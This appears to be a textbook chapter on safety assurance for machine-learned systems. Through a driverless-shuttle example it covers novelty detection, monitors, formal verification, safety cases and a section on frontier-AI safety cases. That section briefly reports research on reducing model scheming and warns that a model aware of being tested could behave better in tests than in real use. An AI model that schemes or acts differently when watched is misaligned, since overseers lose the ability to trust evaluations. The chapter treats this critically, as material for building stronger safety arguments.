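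The threshold determines how many false alarms the detector raises. The shuttle has 2,000 encounters a day, of which about three are of new types. A detector that flags 5 per cent of familiar encounters would raise 100 false alarms a day, and only about one alarm in 36 would be for something new. If the operator can tolerate only two false alarms a day, the detector has to leave 99.9 per cent of familiar encounters unflagged, and it will then miss more of the unfamiliar ones.

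### The impossibility result

The main attraction of this kind of detector is that developers can fit it without any unfamiliar examples. Fang, Li and colleagues, in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), asked whether any such method can be guaranteed to work. They call detection *learnable* if, as the amount of familiar data grows, some method's expected error approaches the lowest that its class of detectors could achieve, whatever the unfamiliar inputs are. They proved that detection is not learnable if the familiar and unfamiliar inputs can follow any distributions.

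The difficulty is that familiar and unfamiliar situations can look the same. Suppose 10 per cent of familiar images and half of flood images show an identical shiny road. If floods make up a share $\alpha$ of what the shuttle meets, flagging every shiny road causes errors at a rate of $0.1(1-\alpha)$, and passing them all causes errors at a rate of $0.5\alpha$. Passing them causes fewer errors only when $\alpha$ is below one sixth. The dry training data are the same whether $\alpha$ is above or below that threshold, so the method has to produce the same detector, which will make the worse choice in one of the two cases.

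Fang and colleagues also proved that detection can be unlearnable even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap, under conditions that many common types of detector meet. An extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), showed that the problem remains when researchers score a detector only on how well it ranks inputs, without a threshold. Detection is learnable in some narrower settings, such as when unfamiliar images clearly differ from familiar ones in both content and style, but the researchers conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

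*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) gives a more optimistic result for cases where every unfamiliar input lies more than some known distance from every possible familiar one. A detector that accepts an input only if it is within that distance of a recorded example never accepts an unfamiliar input, and its false alarms become rarer as the record grows. The paper also confirms that a lack of overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is not enough to make detection learnable, even under a looser definition of learning that sets no fixed limit on how much data the method needs.

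For the shuttle, this rule depends on knowing that every dangerous flood looks at least that different from a dry road. A million dry trips can't establish this, so the developers would have to learn it from floods.

### Whether detectors measure the right thing

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that the usual methods measure either how unusual an input's features are or how unsure the classifier is about its label, and that neither is the same as whether the input comes from a different distribution. They trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The network had not been trained to tell dogs from cats, so the features of the two animals overlapped, and the Mahalanobis detector, which relies on those features, did barely better than chance.

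A classifier's uncertainty is an unreliable sign that an image is unfamiliar. The classifier can be uncertain about a familiar image because it contains several objects, and confident about an object that was not in its training data. When thresholds were set to pass 95 per cent of familiar images, methods based on uncertainty also passed an average of more than 60 per cent of unfamiliar ones across 14 image models.

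This matters for policy B, which fitted the shuttle's dry records but drove into floods. A network that learned only to stop for vehicles is unlikely to represent water. If the monitor uses that network's features, it may fail to detect the flood for the same reason that the shuttle drives into it.

Some proposed remedies have drawbacks. Li and colleagues found that training a model to be unsure about outliers cut its accuracy by more than 10 per cent on familiar objects in changed conditions. Adding an "anything else" category worked only when the new objects resembled the training outliers. Li and colleagues advise developers to decide first whether a system should cope with a change or report it. For example, the shuttle should probably drive through light drizzle but report a flood.

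Barkley and colleagues offer a partial reply by using features from large general-purpose models, which learn from far more varied data than a small classifier does. The usual score for a detector, *AUROC*, is the chance that the detector ranks a random unfamiliar input as stranger than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With the largest image model, the Mahalanobis detector scored 0.97 or more on all the easier tests. On two harder ones it scored 0.865 and 0.908, up from 0.714 and 0.700 with the smallest model. Better features clearly help, but Li and colleagues had also tested a very large model, and even a detector trained on examples of the unfamiliar images made errors on a hard test.

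A detector's measured performance also depends on the test. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) reports that one benchmark's supposedly unfamiliar data included a category from training. Correcting this raised a score from 0.326, worse than guessing, to 0.911. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) ran 21 detectors on 56 versions of one image classifier and found that none was best in every case. Detection improved with the classifier's accuracy up to a point, then got slightly worse. A developer who retrains the driving network therefore has to test the monitor again.

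In *LARAD*, Mu, Chen and Xu (2026) report that when their detector was set to catch 95 per cent of anomalous pixels on one benchmark of strange objects in road scenes, it wrongly flagged about 2.5 per cent of normal pixels. They point out that earlier detectors mostly respond to unusual textures, so they can miss a familiar object in a dangerous place, such as a traffic cone in the middle of a lane. They therefore trained their detector on pictures in which they had moved ordinary roadside objects onto the road. It did less well at finding very small obstacles, scoring 77.8 on a test where another method scored 93.6.

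### What a 95 per cent monitor is worth

Suppose the shuttle would make a dangerous mistake in 100 of every 1,000 unfamiliar encounters, which is about a year's worth. A monitor that catches 95 per cent of unfamiliar encounters hands over 950 of them and misses 50:

| Case | Dangerous mistakes left | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 100 | None |
| Fallback always works, and the misses are typical | 5 | 20-fold |
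| Fallback goes wrong in 1 of 100 handovers, and the misses are typical | 14.5 | 7-fold |
| Fallback always works, but the shuttle would get every missed encounter wrong | 50 | 2-fold |

Whatever confuses the driving network may also confuse the monitor. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) give a related example in a set of safety-argument templates for systems with learned components. If five independent sensors are each right 90 per cent of the time, a majority vote is right 99.1 per cent of the time. But if none of them encountered a certain object in training, they may all miss it. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore recommend giving the monitor a different type of input, and their own example uses no machine learning in either the monitor or the fallback. A float switch in the underpass takes a different type of input and uses no machine learning, but it detects only water.

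The fallback has to suit the situation, because stopping works well in front of a flood but badly on a level crossing. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) adds that a warning is useless if it comes too late for a safe response, so developers should set a deadline for each response. Monitors can also fail by using outdated information or overwhelming people with alerts.

For a language model, the fallback might be a refusal or a transfer to a person. Barkley and colleagues tested detectors on requests that a virtual assistant was not designed to handle. The detectors scored about 0.90 with the largest language model. One of them adds about 5 milliseconds of delay and can reject a request before the model starts to answer. Such a monitor suits an assistant with a narrow job. It is less useful against rare misbehaviour in a general chatbot, because it may flag unusual requests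 that are harmless and miss dangerous ones that look ordinary.

### Evidence for the monitor itself

The 95 per cent figure has to be measured on unfamiliar inputs, since familiar ones show only how often the monitor raises false alarms. To claim a detection rate of at least 95 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, the developers need 59 independent unfamiliar encounters without a miss. To claim a rate of at least 99 per cent with the same confidence, they need 299. Those encounters must also resemble the ones the shuttle will meet, which is hard to show for situations that nobody has foreseen.

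The developers can test the monitor on whole types of situation they left out when designing it, as they do when testing how well a model generalizes. For example, they can design the monitor and set its threshold using stopped lorries, fallen branches and smoke, then test it on floods and loose animals. If it does well on each type when that type is left out, they have some reason to trust it on a new type. Bloomfield and colleagues expect that testing such monitors will require more diverse data than testing the model they monitor, and possibly more of it.

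A monitor meant to make up for missing evidence about unfamiliar situations needs such evidence itself, but its task is easier than the driving software's. It only has to detect that something is wrong, and one response, such as stopping, can be right for many different situations. Its alarms are harder to learn from once it is in service because, as Salako and Muhammad note, a safe outcome after braking doesn't show that braking was necessary.

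### Proving what a network will do

*Formal verification* uses mathematics to show that a system has a stated property for every input in a stated region, including inputs that it never met in training or testing. Suppose a tiny network decides whether the shuttle should stop for water. Its inputs are a depth reading $x$, in tenths of a metre, and an amount of glare $g$ between 0 and 1. It calculates

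$$h_1=\max(0,\,x-g),\qquad h_2=\max(0,\,2g-1),\qquad \text{score}=h_1-h_2$$

and the shuttle stops if the score is above zero. The developers want to prove that it stops whenever the reading is between 30 and 60 cm, so $x$ lies between 3 and 6. Then $h_1$ is at least 3 − 1 = 2 and $h_2$ is at most 1, so the score is at least 1. The shuttle will stop for every combination of depth reading and glare in that region, and there are infinitely many of them. In larger networks, simple limits like these are often too loose to settle the matter, so the verification software divides the region into smaller pieces and tries again.

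The best-known early example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Its designers wanted to replace a table of more than 2 gigabytes with 45 small neural networks, which advise the aircraft to turn left or right or report that there is no conflict. Katz, Barrett and colleagues verified properties of these networks in *Reluplex* (2017). Each network has 300 units that, like $h_1$ and $h_2$, output either zero or a positive number. A naive proof would have to consider up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of zero and positive outputs, but their method avoided most of them. For 42 of the networks, they proved that if another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, the network will not report that there is no conflict. They also found an input for which one network broke a different rule, which gives engineers a specific fault to investigate.

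Verification software can now handle much larger networks. The 2025 benchmarks for VNN-COMP, an annual competition between such programs, still included ACAS Xu, but also small vision transformers and VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters. For image classifiers, the usual property to prove is that the label stays the same when the pixels of one particular picture change by a small amount. A proof about a large network can be easy if only a few pixels are allowed to change, so size alone is a poor guide to difficulty. Other benchmarks concern whether a controller keeps a system stable.

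### The limits of a proof

The proof about approaching aircraft covers only cases where the other aircraft is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away and within about 3.4 degrees of straight ahead, and both aircraft are flying at more than 950 feet per second. The network may behave just as well at half that speed, but the proof doesn't cover that speed.

There is often a larger gap between the numbers a proof covers and the physical conditions they represent. The shuttle's proof is about the depth reading, not the actual depth of the water. If still water sometimes reflects the sensor's signal away and the reading is zero, then $h_1$ is zero, the score can't be positive, and the shuttle drives in. The proof is still correct, but the developers' assumption that deep water always produces a high reading is wrong. Similarly, an engineer could have proved that Ariane 5's alignment software would never overflow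 on an Ariane 4 trajectory, but the rocket would still have been lost because Ariane 5 flew a different trajectory.

The developers can also write down the wrong property. A shuttle that never moves satisfies "stop for deep water", so they also need to prove that it drives on a dry road. To prove that a camera network recognizes a flooded underpass, they would have to define mathematically the set of all images that show one. Nobody can write that definition, which is partly why they use a learned network. Language models have the same problem, since nobody has an exact definition of a harmful answer. Developers can prove that the network's label stays the same under small changes to one flood picture, but the proof doesn't cover the next flood, because pictures of it will differ from the first by more than small changes.

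Bloomfield and colleagues make a similar point about confidence measures that come with mathematical proofs, and ask for evidence that the proofs' assumptions hold. For the shuttle, that evidence would come from testing the depth sensor in real water with different surfaces and lighting. Proof is therefore most useful for parts with a few well-understood inputs, such as the logic that connects a float switch to the brakes.

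The operator can combine all three methods for the underpass. It can close the route when heavy rain is forecast, install a float switch to detect floods that the forecast misses, and prove that a signal from the switch always stops the shuttle.

| | Restriction | Detection | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claim it supports** | The system will rarely meet the situation | The system will usually notice it and hand over safely | The system has the stated property for every input in the region |
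| **Evidence it needs** | How often the situation still arises, and that the system can stop safely | Detection rate on unfamiliar inputs, and tests of the fallback | That the region and property match the real world |
| **Main cost** | Lost service and lost experience | False alarms and extra testing | Expert work and computing time, for a narrow claim |
| **Typical failure** | A dry-day flood from a burst main | Muddy water that looks like road | Deep water that gives a reading of zero |

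## Writing and reviewing the safety case

The town shuttle's developers now have trip records, staged tests, a rain rule, a float switch and a small proof. None of these alone shows that the shuttle is safe enough to carry passengers next year. The safety case has to connect them to that conclusion, and a reviewer reads it to find where the connection fails.

### The parts of a safety case

Engineers often draw a safety case as a tree, with the main claim at the top and records of tests at the bottom. Two notations are common. One is called *claims-arguments-evidence*, after its parts. The other, *Goal Structuring Notation* (GSN), uses slightly different names:

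| Part | Name in GSN | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Goal | Something that is either true or false | The shuttle disobeys fewer than 1 in 100 contradictory hand signals |
| Context | Context | What the words of the claim refer to | Version 4.1, the town route, arm signals by road workers |
| Argument | Strategy | The reason why smaller claims support a larger one | An injury requires the shuttle to disobey and then hit someone |
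| Evidence | Solution | A record that a reviewer can inspect | The log of 368 staged encounters |
| Assumption | Assumption | Something the developers take as true without showing it | Workers on the road signal much as the actors did |

It is easy to confuse claims with evidence. The log of staged encounters is evidence, but "the log shows that the shuttle is safe at hand signals" is a claim that needs an argument about how the staged encounters relate to real ones.

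GSN also has a symbol for a claim that nobody has supported yet, so a diagram can show where the argument is incomplete. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes reusable argument patterns with blanks for the details of each system. These patterns save work, but the paper warns that reusing an argument where it doesn't fit can be dangerous. Ariane 5's engineers made much the same mistake when they treated the inertial unit as already qualified.

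### Splitting the top claim by situation

The top claim in the shuttle's safety case could be that version 4.1 will be acceptably safe on the town route for the next twelve months. The claim's context must include a definition of "acceptably safe". Suppose the council decides that the shuttle must injure someone on fewer than 10 trips per million, which was the old bus's rate. It also sets a separate limit for situations involving hand signals, because a good overall rate could hide a serious danger there.

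The developers then split the claim by how much they know about each situation:

| Situations | Example | Argument | Evidence | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well exercised | A red light | A high failure rate would have shown up by now | 1,000,000 trips without an injury | Whether the record applies in new conditions |
| Rare | Contradictory hand signals | The shuttle passes staged tests that resemble real encounters | 368 staged encounters, checked against 50 real ones | Whether the tests are varied enough |
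| Foreseen but absent | A flooded underpass | The shuttle will seldom meet a flood and will stop if it does | Rainfall and drainage records, tests of the switch and brakes, a proof | What the driving software would do without the switch |
| Unforeseen | None that anyone can name | The shuttle will usually notice and stop, and the operator will learn from each case | The rate of new types, and tests of the monitor on types left out of its design | The failure rate in any particular new situation |

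The developers should not calculate an overall risk for each row and add the four together. The million trips already included hand signals and several new types of encounter a day, so the upper bound of 3 injuries per million trips covers them as a group, provided next year's trips resemble last year's.

Floods are different because the record contains none. With the rain rule in place, the developers expect one trip in a million to meet a flood. Even if all of those trips injured someone, the total would be 4 per million trips, within the council's limit. But if the rule prevents only 90 per cent of flood encounters instead of 99, the shuttle will meet ten floods per million trips and the total could reach 13.

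The float switch protects against that error. If it detects the flood in all 299 tests, the developers can claim with 95 per cent confidence that it detects at least 99 per cent of floods. If the shuttle also stops every time the switch detects a flood, those ten floods add at most 0.1 injuries per million trips. The bound from the trip record also has 95 per cent confidence, so the developers can claim both results together with at least 90 per cent confidence.

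Developers can't give a failure rate for each unforeseen situation, because they don't know what the situations are. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) notes that even collecting data to train a novelty detector is hard, because designers can't easily anticipate how novelty will arise. A more defensible claim is that the operator will notice new hazards and act on them in time. Paterson and colleagues describe a medical example, in which a system that helps doctors diagnose prostate cancer sometimes identified a cancer correctly but marked too little of the tissue. Its developers had not listed this hazard at the design stage, and they went back to their hazard analysis when it emerged in use.

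### What the standards ask about gaps in data

UL 4600, a safety standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision, is built around the safety case. The current edition is the third, from March 2023. UL Standards & Engagement's *Discussing Autonomous Trucking Standards with International Stakeholders* (2023) reports Koopman's explanation that the standard sets goals instead of prescribing how to meet them. Developers have to consider a long list of topics, including incomplete or biased training data, and argue that the risk is acceptable in spite of each one.

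Developers often deal with a gap in the data by excluding the condition from the operational design domain. UL 4600 requires a separate argument for the exclusion. UL (2023) gives the example of a vehicle that isn't meant to drive in snow. Its developers must still show that it can stop safely if unforecast snow begins during a trip, and that this will happen rarely enough for the extra risk of stopping in a lane to be acceptable. The argument for the shuttle's rain rule needs the same two parts. UL describes its requirements as necessary but possibly not sufficient, and leaves others to decide how much risk society should accept.

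AMLAS, the method that Paterson and colleagues present, goes into more detail about the data. It stands for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems, and the developers have to show that their data have four properties. In the worked example, a network learns to recognise British road signs:

| Property | Question | In the road-sign example |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Do the data match the place and equipment of use? | The images came from Germany, so the team had to remove foreign signs |
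| Completeness | Do the data cover the conditions that affect performance? | There were too few images with heavy rain |
| Accuracy | Are the labels right? | Trained staff drew the boxes round the signs, and the team checked a sample |
| Balance | Does each class have enough examples? | Signs about particular wildlife were scarce, so the team merged them into one class |

To be complete, the data should include every combination of conditions that can occur. The example lists six conditions, such as rain, fog and damage to the sign, with three or four levels each, which makes 1,728 combinations before impossible ones are excluded. But the method would have exposed the shuttle's lack of flood data only if someone had listed deep water.

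The team used synthetic images to fill the gap in its heavy-rain data, so the safety case now depends on the synthetic rain resembling real rain. Burton and Herd warn that synthetic data can leave dangerous conditions undiscovered. A reviewer should therefore ask for a test on real images of heavy rain that the team kept out of training. AMLAS already calls for the final test data to be independent of development and to contain more than the usual share of difficult cases.

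ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for road vehicles, builds on ISO 21448. According to its scope in BSI's *Road vehicles safety and artificial intelligence*, it describes properties of AI systems that developers can use to argue that there is no unreasonable risk. UL Solutions' *Safety-Related Systems in Road Vehicles with Artificial Intelligence* lists data handling, safety analysis and post-deployment measures among its topics.

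AMLAS covers a single learned component, mainly one trained on labelled examples. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) presents an argument, also developed at York, that covers the whole system. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. Covering the whole system matters for gaps in data because another part of the system can sometimes make up for them. The shuttle's camera network may never need to recognise floodwater if the float switch, the brakes and the road closure deal with it, but the safety case then has to show that these work together.

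### The hand-signal branch in full

The developers want to support the claim about hand signals from the start of the project. It says that version 4.1 will cause an injury collision at fewer than 1 in 1,000 contradictory hand signals, with 95 per cent confidence. They can't wait for 2,995 real encounters, so they split the claim in two:

- **Argument:** to injure someone, the shuttle has to disobey a signal, and the disobedience has to end in a collision. The chance of an injury is the product of the two.
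- **Claim H1:** the shuttle disobeys fewer than 1 in 100 contradictory signals. The evidence is 368 staged encounters, all of which it handled correctly.
- **Claim H2:** fewer than 1 in 10 disobeyed signals lead to an injury. The evidence is 36 trials on a test track in which engineers forced the shuttle to disobey. Its emergency braking stopped it short of a moving dummy every time.
- **Assumption:** the staged encounters and the dummy vary in the ways that real workers do.

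The results support each claim with 97.5 per cent confidence. Together they give

$$\frac{1}{100}\times\frac{1}{10}=\frac{1}{1{,}000}$$

with at least 95 per cent confidence. The 50 real encounters are too few to establish this rate, but the developers can use them to check the assumption by comparing the workers' gestures, clothes and positions with the actors'.

This argument looks convincing, so the next step is to look for *defeaters*, which are specific reasons to doubt a step in a safety case. Burton and Herd, building on earlier work by Hawkins and colleagues, distinguish doubts about the context, the evidence and the inference. They apply the distinction to a detector that flags unfamiliar inputs in a pedestrian-recognition system. Engineers may be unable to define what counts as unfamiliar (context), may have too few rare events to measure how well the detector works (evidence),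 or may not know whether unfamiliar inputs cause the system's mistakes (inference). More test data would help with the second problem but might not help with the other two.

The same distinction helps a reviewer to find defeaters for the hand-signal branch:

| Doubt about | Defeater | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Context | A new contractor's workers signal with illuminated batons, which no test included | The operator suspends the service at that contractor's sites until the developers have run new tests |
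| Evidence | The tests may have ended as soon as the shuttle stopped, so it could have driven on too early | Resolved: the recordings continue until the worker waves the shuttle on |
| Evidence | Eight actors performed 46 encounters each | **Not resolved** |
| Inference | The dummy walked steadily, but a worker who expects the shuttle to stop may step out suddenly | Resolved: the developers repeat all 36 trials with sudden steps, and the shuttle stops short each time |
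| Inference | The shuttle may obey a stop signal at a green light and be hit from behind | The developers narrow the claim to injuries caused by disobeying |

The last defeater shows a mistake in the logic. The two subclaims cover only injuries that follow disobedience, while the original claim covers every injury collision the shuttle causes at hand signals. The overall limit still applies to injury collisions that don't follow disobedience.

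The unresolved defeater weakens the safety case most. If the shuttle's success depends mostly on who is signalling, the developers have in effect run eight tests instead of 368. Eight successes support an upper bound of only 37 per cent on disobedience, so the bound on injuries rises from 1 in 1,000 to 37 in 1,000.

Suppose the developers then recruit 60 people of different builds, dress them in different clothes, and let them signal in their own way. The shuttle obeys every one. Counting each person as a single test, the bound on disobedience is 6 per cent, and the claim becomes:

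> Over the next twelve months, version 4.1 of the shuttle will injure someone by disobeying a road worker in fewer than 6 of every 1,000 cases of contradictory arm signals on the town route. We are 95 per cent confident of this.

This claim is six times weaker than the original, but the developers can defend it. If the council thinks it too weak, the operator can keep the shuttle away from planned roadworks or pay for more tests.

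### The chance that the argument is wrong

A safety case can contain a mistake that its reviewers miss. In *Probing the Improbable* (2010), Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg explain how this limits the claims anyone can make about very small risks. They write the chance of harm as

$$P(\text{harm})=P(\text{harm}\mid\text{sound})\,P(\text{sound})+P(\text{harm}\mid\text{flawed})\,P(\text{flawed})$$

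Safety cases usually report only the chance of harm if the argument is sound. Suppose the shuttle's developers calculate that, given the float switch, there is a 1 in 10 million chance that a flood will injure a passenger next year. There is also a 1 in 1,000 chance that their argument is flawed, perhaps because debris can jam the switch in a way they haven't considered. If it is flawed, the chance of an injury is 1 in 100. The second term is then

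$$\frac{1}{100}\times\frac{1}{1{,}000}=\frac{1}{100{,}000}$$

The real risk is about a hundred times the calculated risk. Even if the developers improved the calculation until it gave 1 in 10 billion, the total risk would hardly change.

They can lower this floor by adding protection that works even if the argument about the switch is wrong. If a second barrier, such as a gate that staff close by hand, fails in one in ten cases where the switch argument is flawed, the floor falls to 1 in a million. It might fall much further if the two protections had nothing in common, but staff may leave the gate open because they trust the switch.

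The formula's inputs are hard to estimate. A developer could check how many of its approved safety arguments later turned out to be wrong, but most companies have approved too few to measure a rate of 1 in 1,000. The formula is most useful for testing extreme claims. Anyone who reports a risk of 1 in a billion is implicitly claiming that the argument is almost certainly free of serious mistakes, or that a mistake would do almost no harm.

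An error in the developers' explanation also matters less where the shuttle has a long record, as it does for red lights but not for floods. Even if they are wrong about why it stops at red lights, a million trips without an injury are evidence that injuries are rare under those conditions.

### Defeaters or a confidence score

Reviewers disagree about how to judge confidence in the argument as a whole. In *Assurance 2.0*, an approach developed by the computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, developers and reviewers search each step for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt it. They record each defeater and either resolve it or explain why the remaining doubt is acceptable. They aim for an argument strong enough that no credible new information would change the decision. They may also use probabilities, but the search for defeaters comes first.

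A search like this would have caught the eight actors, which a general score for "quality of testing" could easily have hidden. But the result depends on who does the searching. Ariane 5's engineers identified the overflow as a possible defeater and resolved it with an argument that nobody had checked against the new trajectory. A team that wants approval may also list easy doubts and leave out hard ones, so a long list of resolved defeaters doesn't prove that the case is strong.

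Some defeaters can't be resolved. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger et al., 2024) raises eleven "challenge claims" against its own argument about monitoring driverless cars. One is that the world is too complex for any set of indicators to detect every way in which a safety case can become invalid. No finite amount of evidence can refute this claim. The paper responds by looking for signs in operation that this complexity is causing problems, such as accidents that no indicator had warned of.

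The alternative is to give each step a numerical confidence and combine the numbers. Burton and Herd list several methods for this, including Bayesian inference, and note that the inputs and therefore the results depend on subjective judgement. A small difference in judgement can matter a great deal. Suppose a safety case has ten steps and needs all of them to be right:

| Confidence in each step | If errors are independent | If all ten steps depend on one assumption |
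|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 99% |
| 95% | 60% | 95% |

Few reviewers could say whether a step such as "the actors resemble real workers" should be scored at 95 per cent or 99, or how closely its errors are linked to those of the other steps. Yet the overall result could be 60 per cent or 99 depending on these choices. Reviewers also can't tell from a single score which step is weak.

Statistical evidence still needs numbers, because without them a reader couldn't tell that eight actors support a bound of 37 per cent. Burton and Herd conclude that a case for a learned system needs both quantitative evidence and qualitative argument, because every failure rate depends on assumptions that the measurements can't confirm. It seems best to calculate the statistical steps, list defeaters for the rest, and avoid multiplying everything into one score.

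### Safety cases for frontier AI

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models, often called *frontier AI*, have started to borrow the method. Feakins, Habli and Morgan report in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) that Anthropic and Google DeepMind refer to safety cases in their safety frameworks, and that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) made them a research topic in 2024. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) sorts the claims in such cases into types, including claims that hold only under stated constraints and claims that depend on what the system can do.

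*Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024), an early and influential proposal, describes sixteen arguments a developer could use and rates each for practicality, for how much confidence it could give, and for whether it would still work for very powerful systems. None gets the top rating on all three. The highest-ranked arguments rely on monitoring, reading a model's written reasoning, and *testbeds*, in which developers test their methods on stand-in systems.

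Researchers at AISI built on this work with templates for particular arguments. One is an *inability argument* about cyberattacks, in which developers argue that a model is safe because it lacks the skill to do serious harm. The usual evidence is that it fails a set of practice tasks. To get from there to real attacks, the developers need to defend three further claims:

- The practice tasks are no harder than the steps of a real attack.
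- The testers got the best performance out of the model that they could.
- Attackers won't have better tools or more patience than the testers.

Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety engineering, found that in one published template, a claim that the system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks rests directly on evidence, with no argument connecting the two. The developers would need that argument to explain why results from practice tasks apply to real attacks.

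More broadly, they object that these safety cases concentrate on the decision to release a model. Developers test a finished model, find no serious problem and call it safe. Feakins and colleagues contrast this with aircraft engines, which are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not just because they pass final tests. They want a safety case to begin before training, with choices such as which data to leave out, and to continue until the developer retires the model.

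The record of development can contain evidence that final tests can't supply. For example, only the training records can show that safety training consisted almost entirely of chat. But the comparison with engines has limits. Engineers understand fairly well how the design of a fan blade affects its strength, while nobody can predict as well how a change to the training data will affect a language model's behaviour, so a developer who filters out data about weapons still has to test whether the filter worked.

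Feakins and colleagues' own example does not divide its safety claim by situation, so a reader can't tell which untested settings the claim covers. The top claim is that a frontier system does not lead to catastrophic impact. They divide it first by hazard, such as help with weapons of mass destruction or a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims, and then by stage of development. As an example of reducing a risk, they cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research that cut the rate of scheming from more than 10 per cent to less than 1. That drop was also measured in tests, and a model that recognised the tests could have produced it without scheming any less in real use.

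In their 2026 reports, developers made some attempts to connect tests with real use. The most direct was OpenAI's replay of real conversations, which could support a branch of a safety case about ordinary chat but not one about a new tool. Anthropic's figures on test awareness in Claude Mythos 5.2 show a defeater but do not resolve it, as the outside critic cheema objected. A safety case also needs a fresh review for each new model, as AISI's July 2026 incident shows. The institute was still relying on a judgement it had made about earlier models.

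Feakins and colleagues discuss an objection by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks that safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence instead. An employee whose job is to argue that a model is safe does have little reason to look for signs that it isn't. Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for a case that exists only to justify a decision already made. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of gathering evidence about risk throughout development. That reply is persuasive only if someone with no stake in the release has the time and access to look for defeaters.

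The shuttle's four branches would work for a language model too. Suppose a developer plans to let a chatbot move money between its users' bank accounts. Replayed conversations can support claims about ordinary chat, and estimates from the riskiest queries can help with rare dangerous answers. The transfers themselves need staged tests with simulated accounts, a size limit and a rule that users confirm each one. The developer can't give a failure rate for misuse that nobody has foreseen, but can offer monitoring and a promise to switch the feature off.

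### A reviewer's checklist

A reviewer rarely has time to check every step of a long safety case. These questions find many of the serious problems:

1. Does the top claim name the version, place, period, type of harm, rate and confidence?
2. Who decided what risk is acceptable, and did they consult the people who bear it?
3. Think of one common situation, one rare one and one that the developers never mention. Which branch covers each?
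4. What happens if a condition that the developers excluded occurs anyway?
5. Which version of the system produced each piece of evidence?
6. How many of the trials were really different from one another?
7. Does any claim rest directly on evidence, with no argument in between?
8. Where tests stand in for real use, what evidence connects the two?
9. Do protections that the developers call independent share a sensor, a data set or an assumption?
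10. Who searched for defeaters, and could they have delayed the release by finding one?
11. Which doubts remain, and who agreed to accept them?
12. If the main argument is wrong, what limits the harm?

Asking question 6 about the shuttle would have uncovered the eight actors. Question 3 is the best check on the list of situations, because the developers can't prepare for the reviewer's choices.

### When to withdraw the claim

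Developers should decide before release which observations would make them withdraw a claim. UL 4600 requires *safety performance indicators* for this purpose. Each indicator is a measurement with a threshold, attached to a particular claim in the safety case. As Ratiu and colleagues explain, crossing the threshold means the claim is false, but staying within it doesn't prove the claim is true.

Some indicators count harm that has already happened, while others, such as unexpected emergency stops, can give a warning before harm occurs. UL 4600 does not allow developers to rely only on indicators of past harm.

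The shuttle's operator might agree to these rules:

| Observation | What it puts in doubt | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The shuttle disobeys one hand signal, whether or not anyone is hurt | The hand-signal claim | Stop running near roadworks and investigate |
| Workers begin to use signals that the tests left out | The context of that claim | Avoid those sites until new tests are complete |
| The shuttle enters deep water and the float switch does not respond | The flood branch | Close the underpass to the shuttle |
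| More than 40 new types of encounter appear in a week, when the developers expect about 21 | The claim that conditions resemble the record | Reduce speed and look for the cause |
| The shuttle injures someone | Possibly every branch | Stop the fleet until investigators know the cause |
| The developers change the driving software | All evidence from the old version | Keep the old version in service until the developers have reviewed the case |

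The evidence on hand signals allows for a disobedience rate of up to 6 per cent, or about 3 in 50 encounters. The operator would have to see seven disobeyed signals in 50 to contradict that bound with 95 per cent confidence. The threshold is stricter than that because the first disobeyed signal may reveal a fault that engineers can fix.

One injury would not automatically refute the overall claim. With one injury in a million trips, the upper bound is 4.7 per million, still below the council's limit of 10. The operator should stop anyway, because the cause may be a fault that makes a particular situation much more dangerous than average.

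Ratiu and colleagues describe responses that range from lower speeds and a smaller service area to grounding the whole fleet. They say the time available to respond depends on fleet size, since a thousand shuttles with the same fault will meet the dangerous situation a thousand times as often as one. They also propose monitoring the indicators themselves. If someone is injured and no indicator gave a warning, the operator needs better indicators as well as a repair.

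Burton and Herd say that when new observations contradict the safety case, the operator should withdraw the system or restrict its use until the developers can build an argument that accounts for the new knowledge. The operator should put the thresholds for withdrawal and restriction in writing before carrying passengers, and give someone outside the project the authority to enforce them. After an incident, people who want to keep the service running will be tempted to explain it away, as officials did when they treated the damage to *Challenger*'s O-rings as a safety margin.
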